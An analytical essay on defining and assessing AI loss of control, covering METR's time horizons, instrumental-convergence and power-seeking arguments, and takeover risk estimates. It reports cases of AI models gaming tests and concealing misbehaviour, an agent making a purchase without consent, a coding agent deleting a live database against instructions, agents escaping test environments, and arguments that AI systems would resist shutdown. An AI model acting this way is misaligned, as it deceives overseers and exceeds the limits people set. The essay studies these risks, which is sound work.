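In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) describe the same loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. They add that whoever runs the loop must be able to deal with whatever gets in the way, which engineers call requisite variety. An off switch is enough to control a chatbot, but not software that runs a hospital's ventilators, because switching it off could do more harm than the fault. Control also depends on who is trying to exercise it, and at what level. The users whom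 Bing's chatbot threatened could not correct its behaviour, but Microsoft could limit or withdraw it.

Engineers who work on dangerous machinery often describe control as keeping a system within set safety limits. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) apply this approach to AI in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*. They point out that a system can leave its limits while every part works as intended, so checking each part separately is not enough.

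The hardest part of control to verify is the ability to detect misbehaviour. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and noted that the model cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly. METR (2026) found this reassuring in one respect, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. But METR warned that later models might show fewer faults only because they had learned to avoid detection.

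People can control a system that doesn't share their aims. Uuk and colleagues explain that a system stays controllable if it reliably pursues its developers' objectives, but that sufficient safeguards may also keep a misaligned system under control.

### What makes an agent autonomous

An agent's autonomy has several parts, which developers and users can adjust separately. For an agent that books business travel, they are:

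- duration, or how long it works before it stops or reports back;
- access, or what it can reach, such as a web browser, an email account and a company credit card;
- permissions, or what it may do with that access, such as spending up to £500;
- freedom from approval, or which steps it may take without waiting for a person to agree.

An agent that works for a week on an isolated computer may be less dangerous than one that works for ten seconds and can transfer a company's money. Bengio and colleagues add that the risk also depends on how critical the surrounding systems are, since a mistake in a power grid or a cloud computing platform can spread further than one in a diary.

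A limit on what an agent may do may fail if it exists only as a rule the agent has learned. OpenAI trained Operator, an agent that uses websites, to ask for consent before irreversible actions such as purchases. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) recount that when a user asked it only to find the cheapest option, it bought the item without asking. An agent with no way to pay could not have made this mistake, so Stix's team, at the evaluation company Apollo Research, recommends giving an agent only the access and permissions its task requires.

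Each approval step also gives a person a chance to notice a problem and stop it. A developer who removes a step has to rely more on the remaining checks.

### METR's time horizon

The best-known measure of how much an AI system could do alone is METR's time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person takes to do it. METR times people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and runs the model on the same tasks. It then fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and the time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

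Suppose that the odds of success fall in proportion to the length of the task:

odds of success = time horizon ÷ task length

A model with a ten-hour horizon then has 10 to 1 odds of succeeding at a one-hour task, or a 91% success rate. It succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of two and a half hours and 20% of the time on tasks of 40 hours. Real curves can be steeper or flatter, but a model always fails at some tasks much shorter than its horizon. Someone who leaves the ten-hour model alone with ten one-hour jobs should expect about one failure and may not know which job failed.

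The time horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the AI runs, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* explains. It also doesn't measure how much autonomy the system is given. A company can require a model with a long horizon to ask permission at every step, or let one with a short horizon run unsupervised.

METR published its latest update on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that abilities useful for AI research are also getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the technology publication The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of these tasks is doubling about every 3.6 months, which would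 multiply it by ten in a year. But the models still do worse than people on open-ended work that needs judgement.

METR's result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR counted cheating. The model had cheated in some tasks, for example by extracting hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
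| Count as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure may understate what the model could do without cheating, while counting it as success credits the model with work it did not do. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating removes all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks. METR judged from other test scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI had the right to approve METR's report, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

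Results from ordinary work are much lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in November 2026, estimates that the company's agents completed without help 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. That suggests a 50% horizon of two or three hours. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing some of the code that runs finished models.

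The writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's chart greatly overestimates what AI can do in real research, because tests favour clear-cut tasks that a computer can mark. His explanation is plausible, though OpenAI's figures are estimates for a different set of tasks. Those figures are probably the better guide for deciding how long to leave an agent alone in an office, but they doubled in seven months, so a limit based on them would soon be out of date.

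### How lasting the loss must be

In aviation, loss of control can mean that an aircraft has left its intended flight path, and the pilot may regain control seconds later. Writers on AI disagree about whether loss of control over an AI system can be that brief.

In the International AI Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues define loss of control strictly, as including only cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. They think this would require highly capable systems, a tendency in those systems to undermine control, and a setting that gives them the opportunity to do so.

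The 2025 edition required "no clear path to regaining control". Stix and colleagues pointed out that it was unclear whether this included cases where people could regain control at great cost. The 2026 wording includes them. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) bases his emergency planning on whether regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. If it is extremely costly, governments need a plan for containing the system. If it is impossible, a response plan is useless, and governments can only reduce the risk beforehand, for instance by making sure that people can physically shut down power plants. He adds that permanent loss of control need not end in extinction.

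The European Union's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI, which helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act, defines loss of control more loosely. As Barrett and colleagues quote it, loss of control concerns people losing "the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Losing any one of these abilities is enough, and the wording doesn't require the loss to last.

Read literally, this covers events that have already happened. Stix and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that wiped a company's live database after people had told it not to make changes. They doubt that the Code's drafters meant to include such cases, because the Code treats loss of control as a systemic risk, and a systemic risk must have a significant impact on the EU market.

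The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy focuses on how a system interprets what people want. Uuk and colleagues summarise his four kinds of control, which an assistant told to "clear my diary for Friday" can illustrate:

- Explicit control means that the system follows orders literally. The assistant deletes everything, including a reminder to take medicine.
- Implicit control means that it interprets orders with common sense. The assistant moves the meetings and keeps the reminder.
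- Intention-based control means that it works out what the person probably wants. The assistant realises that its user wants a day off, and also declines new invitations.
- Delegated control means that it acts without an order, on what it believes people would approve of. The assistant notices that its user is tired and clears Friday by itself.

Yampolskiy argues that literal obedience by an AI system is unsafe, and that full delegation to it amounts to losing control. Between these extremes, a system with more freedom to interpret its orders makes fewer mistakes from taking them literally but is harder to control. Complete obedience is also impossible, since no system can obey the order "disobey my orders".

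Uuk and colleagues define loss of control as a failure of implicit or intention-based control, in which developers can no longer reliably predict or steer the system. Control probably does not require prediction. DeepMind could not predict AlphaGo's moves, but it could stop the program at any time.

### Three degrees of loss

Stix and colleagues propose degrees of loss of control instead of a single definition. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four official or expert definitions. Only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic damage. They then divided such events into three groups:

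- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience, and people can contain it fairly easily.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain.
- Strict loss of control is permanent and affects humanity as a whole, as extinction would.

The line between deviation and bounded loss is $1.4 billion of damage. The United States government had used $1 billion in 2011 as its threshold for a cyberattack on data to count as a national event, and Stix's team adjusted the figure for inflation. To plot events of very different sizes on one graph, the researchers gave each a score:

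score = 100 × log₁₀(damage in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(550 trillion)

The $1.4 billion threshold scores 62. The least costly of the 12 scenarios, at $30 billion, scores 71, and the most costly, at $550 trillion, scores 100. Eight scenarios were bounded and four were strict. None resembled anything that had happened by 2025.

The graph has separate axes for severity and persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt), but the researchers used the same dollar estimate for both, while acknowledging that the two can differ. An event that does enormous damage in a minute and then stops would therefore score as highly persistent, while a small system that nobody can ever switch off would score low on persistence, even though permanence is what makes loss of control frightening.

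Chin and colleagues define control in terms of people instead of AI systems, as the ability to set achievable goals and reliably achieve them, so people can lose it without any AI system gaining it. If AI disrupted the food supply, people would have lost control over something they care about, even if every system involved still followed orders. This definition draws attention to harms that the other definitions miss, but it hardly distinguishes the effects of AI from those of a flood or a strike, which can also stop people from reaching their goals. Chin and colleagues accept that, by their definition, the potential for loss of control has existed for a long time.

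### Active and passive loss

Loss of control is active when an AI system works against oversight, for example by disabling a monitor, and passive when people hand over decisions until they can no longer direct what happens. Uuk and colleagues describe how competition and trust in AI can lead people to delegate important decisions, which then become too complex or opaque for anyone to oversee. Passive loss doesn't require a misaligned system, and it may be impossible to identify a moment when control was lost.

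There is some evidence of the habits that could lead to passive loss of control. Bengio and colleagues cite a clinical study in which doctors became about 6% worse at finding tumours without AI after several months of using it. In another experiment, 2,784 people labelled data with an AI system's help and were less likely to correct its mistakes when doing so took extra effort. These effects are mild, and doctors who lose some skill can presumably recover it with practice. Recovering it would be much harder for a profession that no longer trained anyone to read scans without AI.

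Gruetzemacher makes a similar division between adversarial loss, where an AI system intentionally undermines control, and accidental loss. But his accidental category also includes groups of agents that interact too quickly for people to intervene, even if none of them resists oversight and people have not gradually come to depend on them. He recommends escalating measures against an adversary because it adapts. Automatic circuit-breakers, like those that halt stock markets, should work against an accidental spiral because it ends when something breaks the connection between the systems.

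### Four hard cases

The definitions give different answers in the following cases. The first is Bing's threatening chatbot, and the other three are invented.

- An agent leaves its test environment and copies files from another company. Its operators notice and stop it after two days, at little cost.
- Several firms' AI trading agents react to one another's sales, and prices collapse. An automatic halt stops them after ten minutes, by which time investors have lost $5 billion in trades that nobody can reverse.
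- A benefits office uses AI to decide claims, and the clerks who knew how to do this have left. The system follows its instructions, but if the office switched it off, nobody would get paid.

| Test for loss of control | Chatbot | Two-day agent | Trading agents | Benefits office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control is extremely costly or impossible to regain | No | No | No | Perhaps, in passive form |
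| People cannot reliably direct, modify or shut down the model | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Degree of loss, by economic damage | Deviation | Deviation | Bounded | Deviation, if it fits at all |
| Developers cannot reliably predict or steer the system | Yes | Yes | Yes | Outside its scope |
| People cannot set goals and reliably achieve them | Yes, for the user | Yes, for the operators | Yes, for investors | Only if the system fails or the office wants to change it |

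Bengio and colleagues call the chatbot misaligned but do not treat its threats as loss of control, which fits how easily Microsoft limited it. The agent that nobody directed for two days comes closer to loss of control. If its operators simply weren't watching, better monitoring would have been enough. If they were watching and could not stop it, they might have been no more able to stop it on a third day, and only luck would separate this case from a lasting loss.

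The trading agents show why it matters whose costs count. Investors lost $5 billion before people regained control, but regaining control cost almost nothing. Judged by its damage, the event is a bounded loss of control, but Stix and colleagues also describe bounded events as difficult to contain, and this one was not. They compare persistence to how hard it is to stop the next domino in a row from falling, not to whether anyone can stand the fallen ones up again. The irreversible trades therefore don't make the event persistent, but it would have been persistent if the agents had kept finding ways round the halt.

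A literal reading of the EU Code seems too narrow for the benefits office. It would find no loss of control because the office still has an off switch, but the office can't use the switch without leaving people unpaid. While the system works well, the office also meets Chin and colleagues' test for control, since it sets the goal of paying people and achieves it. Problems arise when the rules change, or when the system starts refusing valid claims and no clerk can tell. The clerks losing their jobs is a separate harm from the office losing the ability to check its own decisions. Whether the loss is extremely costly to reverse depends on how quickly the office could train new clerks and whether other offices still employ people who could teach them.

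### Why the choice matters

Loss of control is common and usually mild under a loose definition, but under a strict one it is extremely serious and has not yet been observed. Arguments that switch between the two definitions can mislead. Someone might say that loss of control has already happened, which is true of Bing's chatbot in the loose sense, and that it could end humanity, which is a claim about the strict sense. Together, these statements make it sound as though extinction has already begun. It is also a mistake to conclude from a list of minor mishaps that loss of control in the strict sense would be harmless.

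The definition of loss of control also matters in law. Stix and colleagues note that California's Senate Bill 53 lists loss of control among the critical safety incidents that AI developers must report. A federal bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would define the term to include a system behaving contrary to its instructions, which could cover an assistant that books the wrong train. Stix and colleagues warn that definitions this broad could lead officials to raise false alarms and then to dismiss the real danger as speculation.

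But a regulator that acted only on cases meeting the strict definition would act only once control had become extremely costly or impossible to regain. Stix and colleagues accept that some deviations may be early warnings of worse events. The strict definition is the better one for the term, provided that developers also record smaller failures, how long each went unnoticed, and what it took to stop it.

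## The argument that growing autonomy could threaten people

No AI system has yet caused a loss of control in the strict sense, so the argument for fearing it is about what more capable systems would do. Most current versions of the argument share five premises. Each premise concerns one of the three factors that Bengio and colleagues consider necessary for loss of control: the systems' capability, their propensity to undermine control, and an environment that gives them the opportunity.

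1. People will give AI systems long tasks and wide permissions (environment).
2. Some of these systems will have acquired aims that nobody intended (propensity).
3. Staying in operation, gaining resources and avoiding correction help with most aims, so such systems will tend to pursue them (propensity).
4. Some of the systems will be able to defeat human countermeasures (capability).
5. Competition will lead people to deploy them anyway (environment).

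Together these premises describe active loss of control, not the passive kind.

### Long tasks and wide permissions

The main reason to expect AI systems to be given wide permissions is economic. The philosopher Christian Tarsney points out in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) that companies have a strong motive to build systems that can carry out complicated plans by themselves, because such systems can replace human labour. AI systems are also improving quickly at paid work. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who helped to invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, cites a benchmark of freelance jobs that take about ten hours each. AI systems did fewer than 2% of them acceptably a year ago and now manage about 40%, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026).

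Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that AI systems will be given wider permissions so fast. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that a technology spreads only as quickly as organisations can adapt to it, and most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. A hospital, for example, may take years to trust software after a laboratory has finished it. Both men contributed to Bengio's report, Narayanan as a senior adviser alongside Hinton, so the report's contributors disagree on this point.

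However, the argument doesn't depend on hospitals moving quickly, because AI companies are among the heaviest users of their own agents and can widen an agent's permissions without waiting for anyone else. In BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*, Christiano says he expects that people will soon find large parts of AI development extremely hard to follow and will have to rely on AI systems to review other AI systems. This premise has the best support of the five.

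### Aims that nobody intended

Training can produce unintended aims, as the agent that ran past the coin showed. Thorstad (2026) collects other examples in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Researchers rewarded one agent for seeing as few unwatered tomatoes as possible, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Another agent learned to harvest trees where they were plentiful, and where they weren't, it kept chopping as fast as it could until it had cleared them all.

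But Thorstad, a philosopher, denies that such examples support the version of the premise that the argument needs. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. To threaten humanity, a system would have to care far too little about people losing power, or care so much about something else that getting enough of it would outweigh that loss. No known case comes close to this, and many of them involve very simple systems.

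Thorstad also argues that language models understand instructions too well to make the cruder mistakes. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligent system that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumours to run more trials. Thorstad put this plan to GPT-4o, which rejected it and gave sensible moral reasons. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a system that took its orders so literally would fail at unimportant jobs long before anyone trusted it with important ones.

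Hinton replies that understanding what people want is different from wanting it. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, quotes him as saying that getting a system to produce answers people like "is not the same as ensuring that it is pursuing goals we intended". GPT-4o's refusal shows that it can recognise an appalling plan when someone describes it, but is weaker evidence of what an agent would do halfway through a long task, especially since a model's stated views can be a poor guide to its later behaviour. Early failures also reveal only faults that show up in small jobs. They would not reveal an aim that a system conceals or can pursue only with wide permissions. Thorstad accepts that a system that wanted to disempower people would be unlikely to announce it.

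There is strong evidence that AI systems acquire unintended aims, but little evidence that they acquire drastically bad ones. A defender of the argument therefore relies heavily on the next premise, which implies that even a fairly ordinary aim would be dangerous.

### Why survival might help with almost any goal

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is a means to some further goal. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (in 2008) and the philosopher Nick Bostrom (in 2012) argued that intelligent systems with very different final goals would share several instrumental goals, called convergent because they help with almost any final goal. Bostrom listed preserving oneself, keeping one's present goals, improving one's own thinking, developing better technology and acquiring more resources. The computer scientist Stuart Russell illustrates self-preservation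 with the remark that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Bostrom also proposed the orthogonality thesis, that intelligence is compatible with more or less any final goal, so a very intelligent system need not have humane goals.

LeCun has long thought that this argument mistakenly attributes human psychology to machines. In 2019 he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people seek dominance because evolution gave them that drive, and that a machine would lack it unless someone built it in. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tested this claim mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, without assuming any human drives.

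They describe an environment as a finite set of states, with actions that lead from one state to another. A goal is a list of rewards, one for each state. The power of a state is how well an agent starting there could do on average, across many possible goals:

power(s) = (1 − γ) ÷ γ × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

V(s) is the most reward that an agent with a particular goal can collect from state s onwards. R(s) is the reward for starting in s, which Turner's team subtracts because the agent has no control over it. γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count compared with earlier ones. The fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

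Suppose the reward for each state is a random number between 0 and 1. Shutdown is a single state that the agent can never leave, so the agent's power there is 1/2, the average of one random number. If the agent can instead stay where it is or move permanently to one other state, its power is 2/3, the average of the higher of two random numbers. Now suppose an agent that cares only about the long run must choose between shutdown and a room that contains two states where it can stay. Each of the three states is equally likely to have the highest reward, so the agent would choose the room for two goals in three. If the room contained 99 such states, the agent would choose it for 99 goals in 100.

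The general theorem extends this counting. If one choice opens up a copy of every option that another choice does, plus others, then for any goal, at least as many reshufflings of its rewards favour the first choice as favour the second. Turner's team illustrates this with the video game Pac-Man. For most goals, including those unrelated to the game's score, the best long-run strategy avoids immediate death by ghosts, because a living player can reach many more states.

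The theorem assumes:

- an environment with a finite number of states, in which the agent always knows which state it is in;
- an agent whose behaviour is optimal for its reward, which trained systems rarely achieve in complicated settings;
- that every way of reshuffling the rewards counts equally.

Turner and colleagues expect their main conclusions to hold more widely. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, replaced the requirement of optimal behaviour with a weaker one, that changing a decision-maker's settings can redirect its choices from one outcome to another. But the original team pointed out that designers usually try to specify a good reward, so the goals of real systems aren't a random sample. They did not claim to know when an agent that seeks power in their sense would take it from others.

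### What counting goals leaves out

Thorstad mainly objects to counting all possible goals equally. Most ways of reshuffling a kind person's values would make them a robber, but that doesn't mean they came close to becoming one, because upbringing doesn't choose values at random. Training doesn't choose an AI system's goals that way either. If it tends to produce systems that accept shutdown, the number of other possible goals doesn't matter.

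Thorstad also shows that counting states can easily give a silly answer. Suppose that designers replace the single shutdown state with a "Dreamland" of many connected states, in each of which the agent harmlessly counts sheep and from which it can never return. If Dreamland has eight states and the room has two, then by this count 80% of goals would lead the agent to Dreamland. Either this is a remarkably easy solution to the shutdown problem, or a sensible agent would see that the dream states are much alike, in which case counting states was never a good guide to what it would do. He has some sympathy for the second answer.

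In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow separates the claim that power would be useful to have from the claim that it would be rational to pursue, which people often merge when arguing about instrumental goals. Being a billionaire would help Gallow with his aims, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because the attempt would take too much time and would probably fail. A superintelligent system whose only goal was to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would have no reason to hoard resources first, since that would delay the milk.

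Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that a system's desires are random, and asks which choices it would then be more likely than not to make. He finds tendencies to leave less to chance, to preserve its present desires and to keep more choices open for later. He finds no general tendency to seek survival, self-improvement or resources. He concludes that these tendencies support Bostrom's fear of catastrophe weakly at best. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes even the tendency to preserve desires, arguing that rationality does not require an agent to keep its goals.

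Tarsney defends more of the original idea. He also assumes rational agents with randomly drawn goals, but his agents maximise expected utility, meaning they weigh how good each outcome would be by its probability. He measures an agent's power by the range of probabilities over outcomes it could bring about. If one option extends this range in every direction, an agent with random goals will almost certainly take it. Survival usually extends the range in this way, because a surviving agent can nearly always do nothing and so bring about the same outcomes as if it had been destroyed.

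Most real choices involve trade-offs, though, and there the prediction fails. Suppose that four outcomes are possible and that an agent may choose between two powers. It can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely, or it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others. With utility running from 0 to 1, two agents would value these powers as follows:

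| Power | Agent that dreads one outcome and likes the other three | Agent that wants one outcome and dislikes the other three |
|---|---|---|
| Rule out one outcome | 1 | 1/3 |
| Raise one outcome to 1/2 | 5/6 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please takes the first power, and one that is hard to please takes the second. Nobody can say which power a randomly chosen agent would prefer without knowing more about where its goals come from. Tarsney proves that no measure of power avoids this problem in every case.

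He makes an exception for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. Being able to bring about almost any outcome is attractive whatever the agent's goal, unless it already expects to do very well or would lose a lot by trying. The thesis predicts much less in a world where many powerful parties keep one another in check. The claim about instrumental goals therefore depends partly on the claim about capability, because a system has more reason to seek this kind of power the more likely it is to succeed.

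Even if an AI system wants power, the strength of that desire matters. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AI systems with states, which seek power but don't usually obliterate all their competitors, perhaps because they place at least some value on the welfare of foreigners. The modest premise that an agent with a job to finish has some reason not to be stopped holds up fairly well against these objections. The stronger claim that it would seek control over humanity needs a further premise about what it wants and how little it cares about everything else.

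### Hinton's derived subgoals

In 2026, Hinton argued that AI systems could come to threaten people while pursuing goals that people gave them. "We give them goals, and from those goals they derive other goals," he says in IBTimes UK's *'We Can't Outthink Them'*, adding that people don't necessarily know what those other goals will be. His example is a system that is told to reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere and concludes that it should eliminate people.

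He qualified this in a September interview with the Atlantic, which Ma reports. He said that only a moderately intelligent agent would make that mistake, and that a really smart one would see that people want less carbon dioxide to have a better world to live in. On this view, greater intelligence makes the carbon dioxide disaster less likely, which is close to Thorstad's point about cancer.

Hinton's remaining worry is about control. He argues that a system may protect its own survival in order to carry out its task, and that one much cleverer than people would often take control from them simply "because that's the way to get stuff done". He thinks a very benevolent system would push people aside only when its mission required it. He says that today's systems care mainly about achieving whatever goal they are given, and that if they cared mainly about human well-being, "maybe we're safer".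 He would like developers to give them something like maternal instincts, so that they want to protect people.

This version is more persuasive than the carbon dioxide story because it requires neither malice nor stupidity. Capable deputies in offices often work around slow managers. But the argument assumes that the system ranks finishing the task above an instruction to stop, and developers can train for the opposite ranking. Whether they succeed depends on whether the system learns unintended aims, which general facts about subgoals cannot settle.

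### Defeating countermeasures

Hinton's case for the fourth premise rests mostly on analogy. Field reports that he compared human supervision of a much more intelligent system to a five-year-old supervising a tough adult, and said there are few examples in nature of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one. LeCun rejects this step. A prison guard, for example, doesn't need to be cleverer than the prisoners. Narayanan and Kapoor argue more generally that what matters is power, the ability to change the world, and that people have always extended theirs with tools, which now include AI. Many safeguards, such as narrow permissions, automatic cut-offs, monitoring and ordinary computer security, also work without outthinking the AI.

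In his Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Christiano listed hacking, politics and persuasion, drones and robots, and new weapons as areas where he expects AI systems to have advantages (Wiblin, 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). He suggested that if progress continues as it has since 2018, the world could in four years have billions of systems that outperform the best people at everything and think far faster (BetaKit, 2026, *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says*). A month before the lectures, he had said there was "a real chance" that within 6 to 18 months people would find it very hard to prevail against such systems if the systems wanted to escape control.

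The forecast depends on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, so that each advance speeds up the next. Two months before the lectures, Christiano had put the chance of sustained acceleration at about 50%. By November he put it at about two-thirds, though he said his data deserved little confidence. He raised it partly because he thought AI had made more progress in mathematics in October than in the previous decade. He acknowledges that machine learning is messier than mathematics and short of computing power. Christiano says that three researchers from METR spent weeks examining private data at Anthropic and came to a similar view but could not publish the results, so outsiders cannot check an important piece of the evidence.

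The official assessment is more cautious. The Korea Times' *AI industry debate* reports that Bengio's team found the beginnings of some of the necessary abilities in current systems but judged them too weak for a loss of control. That assessment dates from February 2026, before agents at several companies got out of their test environments that summer. Those escapes are some evidence for the premise, although the agents had not overcome determined and well-prepared opponents. Fei-Fei Li, who runs the AI company World Labs and shared a stage with Hinton in August, asked for "science, not science fiction" in the debate. The request is fair, but it is hardest to meet for this premise because nobody can safely run the decisive experiment.

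How people respond to a first warning may matter more than how clever either side is. Suppose that a safeguard catches 99 of every 100 attempts to get round it, and that the attempts are independent. If people withdraw a system the first time they catch it, it succeeds only if its very first attempt works, a chance of 1%. If they patch the gap and put the system back to work each time, its chance over 100 attempts is:

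1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

The same safeguard is either very good or nearly useless, depending on whether its owners can afford to stop.

### Competition

The last premise concerns whether AI developers can stop without falling behind their competitors. In 2023, Hinton worried that Google and Microsoft would lock themselves into a race. Christiano adds that not using AI systems is also risky when other people, companies and countries are using them. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, accused that company and OpenAI of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence".

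Narayanan and Kapoor regard competitive races as an old problem that societies handle one industry at a time. They give the example of self-driving cars, where companies with poor safety records fell behind. Customers, insurers and regulators punish a firm whose product hurts people, so competition can favour caution. Recent events partly support this view. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra at a commercial cost, and Ma reports that OpenAI and SpaceX have backed Anthropic's call to slow the development of the most advanced models.

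Market pressure works best against harms that are frequent, visible and easy to trace to a firm. An extremely rare and very large disaster has none of these features until it happens, and most of its victims would not be the firm's customers. One careful firm is also not enough. If ten developers each had a 90% chance of holding back a dangerous system, and decided independently, the chance that all ten would do so is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. In practice they don't decide independently, which is the reason for asking them to coordinate. Hinton thinks the companies' promises are better than nothing, but he wants governments to require independent testing, with rules that steer AI development rather than slow it.

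Andrew Ng, the founder of DeepLearning.AI and a former head of Google Brain, thinks the warnings are a competitive tactic. He said at the same event as Hinton and Li that "the same people" keep changing their story to stop others from releasing free software. If Ng is right, acting on the argument could leave a few large firms in charge, which would be a real harm. But the warnings could be true even if they benefit the people making them, and Ng's accusation is not relevant to the other four premises.

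### Multiplying the premises

An argument with several premises is only as likely to hold as all of them are to be true together. Joe Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated this probability for a closely related argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), first circulated in 2021. He estimated how likely each of six premises was to come true by 2070, assuming the earlier ones had.

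| Premise | Carlsmith's probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Building powerful AI agents becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Aligned ones are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive | 40% | 21% |
| Some misaligned ones seek power over people in high-impact ways | 65% | 14% |
| The problem grows until humanity is fully disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
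| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5%, and in 2022 raised his estimate to more than 10%. The table makes it easy to see where people disagree. Someone who doubled both of the 40% figures would get about 21%, four times Carlsmith's original answer. Someone who agreed with Thorstad about misalignment might cut the third row to 5% and get a result below 1%.

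Critics of this method object that the number of steps affects the answer. Multiplying six premises at 90% each gives 53%. If a writer splits every premise in two and still feels 90% sure of each, the answer falls to 28%, although nothing about the world has changed. The product also covers only one route to disaster. If the fourth premise is false, people might still lose control passively, or someone might misuse a system that works perfectly.

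A more technical difficulty is that the premises share causes. Suppose that five premises are each 80% likely if AI turns out to be hard to control and each 40% likely if it turns out to be easy, and that the two cases are equally probable. Each premise taken alone then has a probability of 60%, and multiplying gives:

0.6⁵ ≈ 8%

But the correct answer averages the two cases:

½ × 0.8⁵ + ½ × 0.4⁵ ≈ 17%

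Anyone who learned that the first four premises were true should conclude that AI is probably hard to control, and raise their estimate for the fifth from 60% to about 78%. Carlsmith's multiplication is valid because each of his probabilities is conditional on the earlier premises. But people may be unable to imagine that four doubtful premises are true and then adjust the fifth estimate by enough. Tarsney's result supports this worry, because a system that is more likely to defeat countermeasures also has more reason to try.

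Writing out the steps to an AI takeover still has an advantage over making a single guess at its probability. A detailed story can feel more likely than any of its steps, although it cannot be, and listing the steps corrects for this mistake.

### Current estimates

Recent estimates differ in the event they describe and the years they cover, as well as in the number.

| Who and when | Event | Period | Estimate |
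|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton, December 2024 | AI causes human extinction | 30 years | 10% to 20% |
| Coxon, September 2026 | AI causes human extinction | 10 years | 10% |
| Christiano, September 2026 | Catastrophic loss of control | 1 year | 4% |
| Christiano, September 2026 | Catastrophic loss of control | 3 years | 15% |
| Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover, if developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can | None given | "something like a coin flip" |

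Hinton's figures come from La Nouvelle Tribune (2026), and Christiano's September figures come from a Gizmodo report cited by Infobae. Spread evenly over 30 years, Hinton's range amounts to about 1% to 2% in any three-year period, far below Christiano's 15%, but the two aren't directly comparable because people could survive a takeover. Christiano defines a takeover as AI systems pursuing goals and deciding what happens on Earth, while anyone who tried to stop them, including the US president, would be as helpless as one person facing the US military. He thinks it "reasonably likely" that many people would die.

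His September figures also imply that the risk rises after the first year. If it stayed at 4% a year, it would reach about 11.5% over three years. A total of 15% requires a risk of nearly 6% in each of the second and third years, which fits his November remark that much of the risk lies further in the future.

In the lectures, Christiano spoke of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" without attaching a percentage. He said he had no quantitative model or comparable past events to draw on, so any number would be "someone's subjective opinion". His coin-flip estimate, often repeated without its condition, applied to the fastest and easiest path of development, which he does not expect the industry to take, and he said he hoped the real probability was much lower. But he also called the risk exceptionally high even with realistic government responses, and told his audience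 that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most of them.

Christiano has an unusual view of the field because he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026 and earlier led safety work at the US government's main AI agency, though he was speaking for himself. Gizmodo noted that urgency helps some AI safety organisations raise money, but thought it would be cynical to consider only that. Christiano runs one such organisation, the Alignment Research Center, and puts its chance of success closer to 10% than to 50%, an estimate that probably does little to attract donors.

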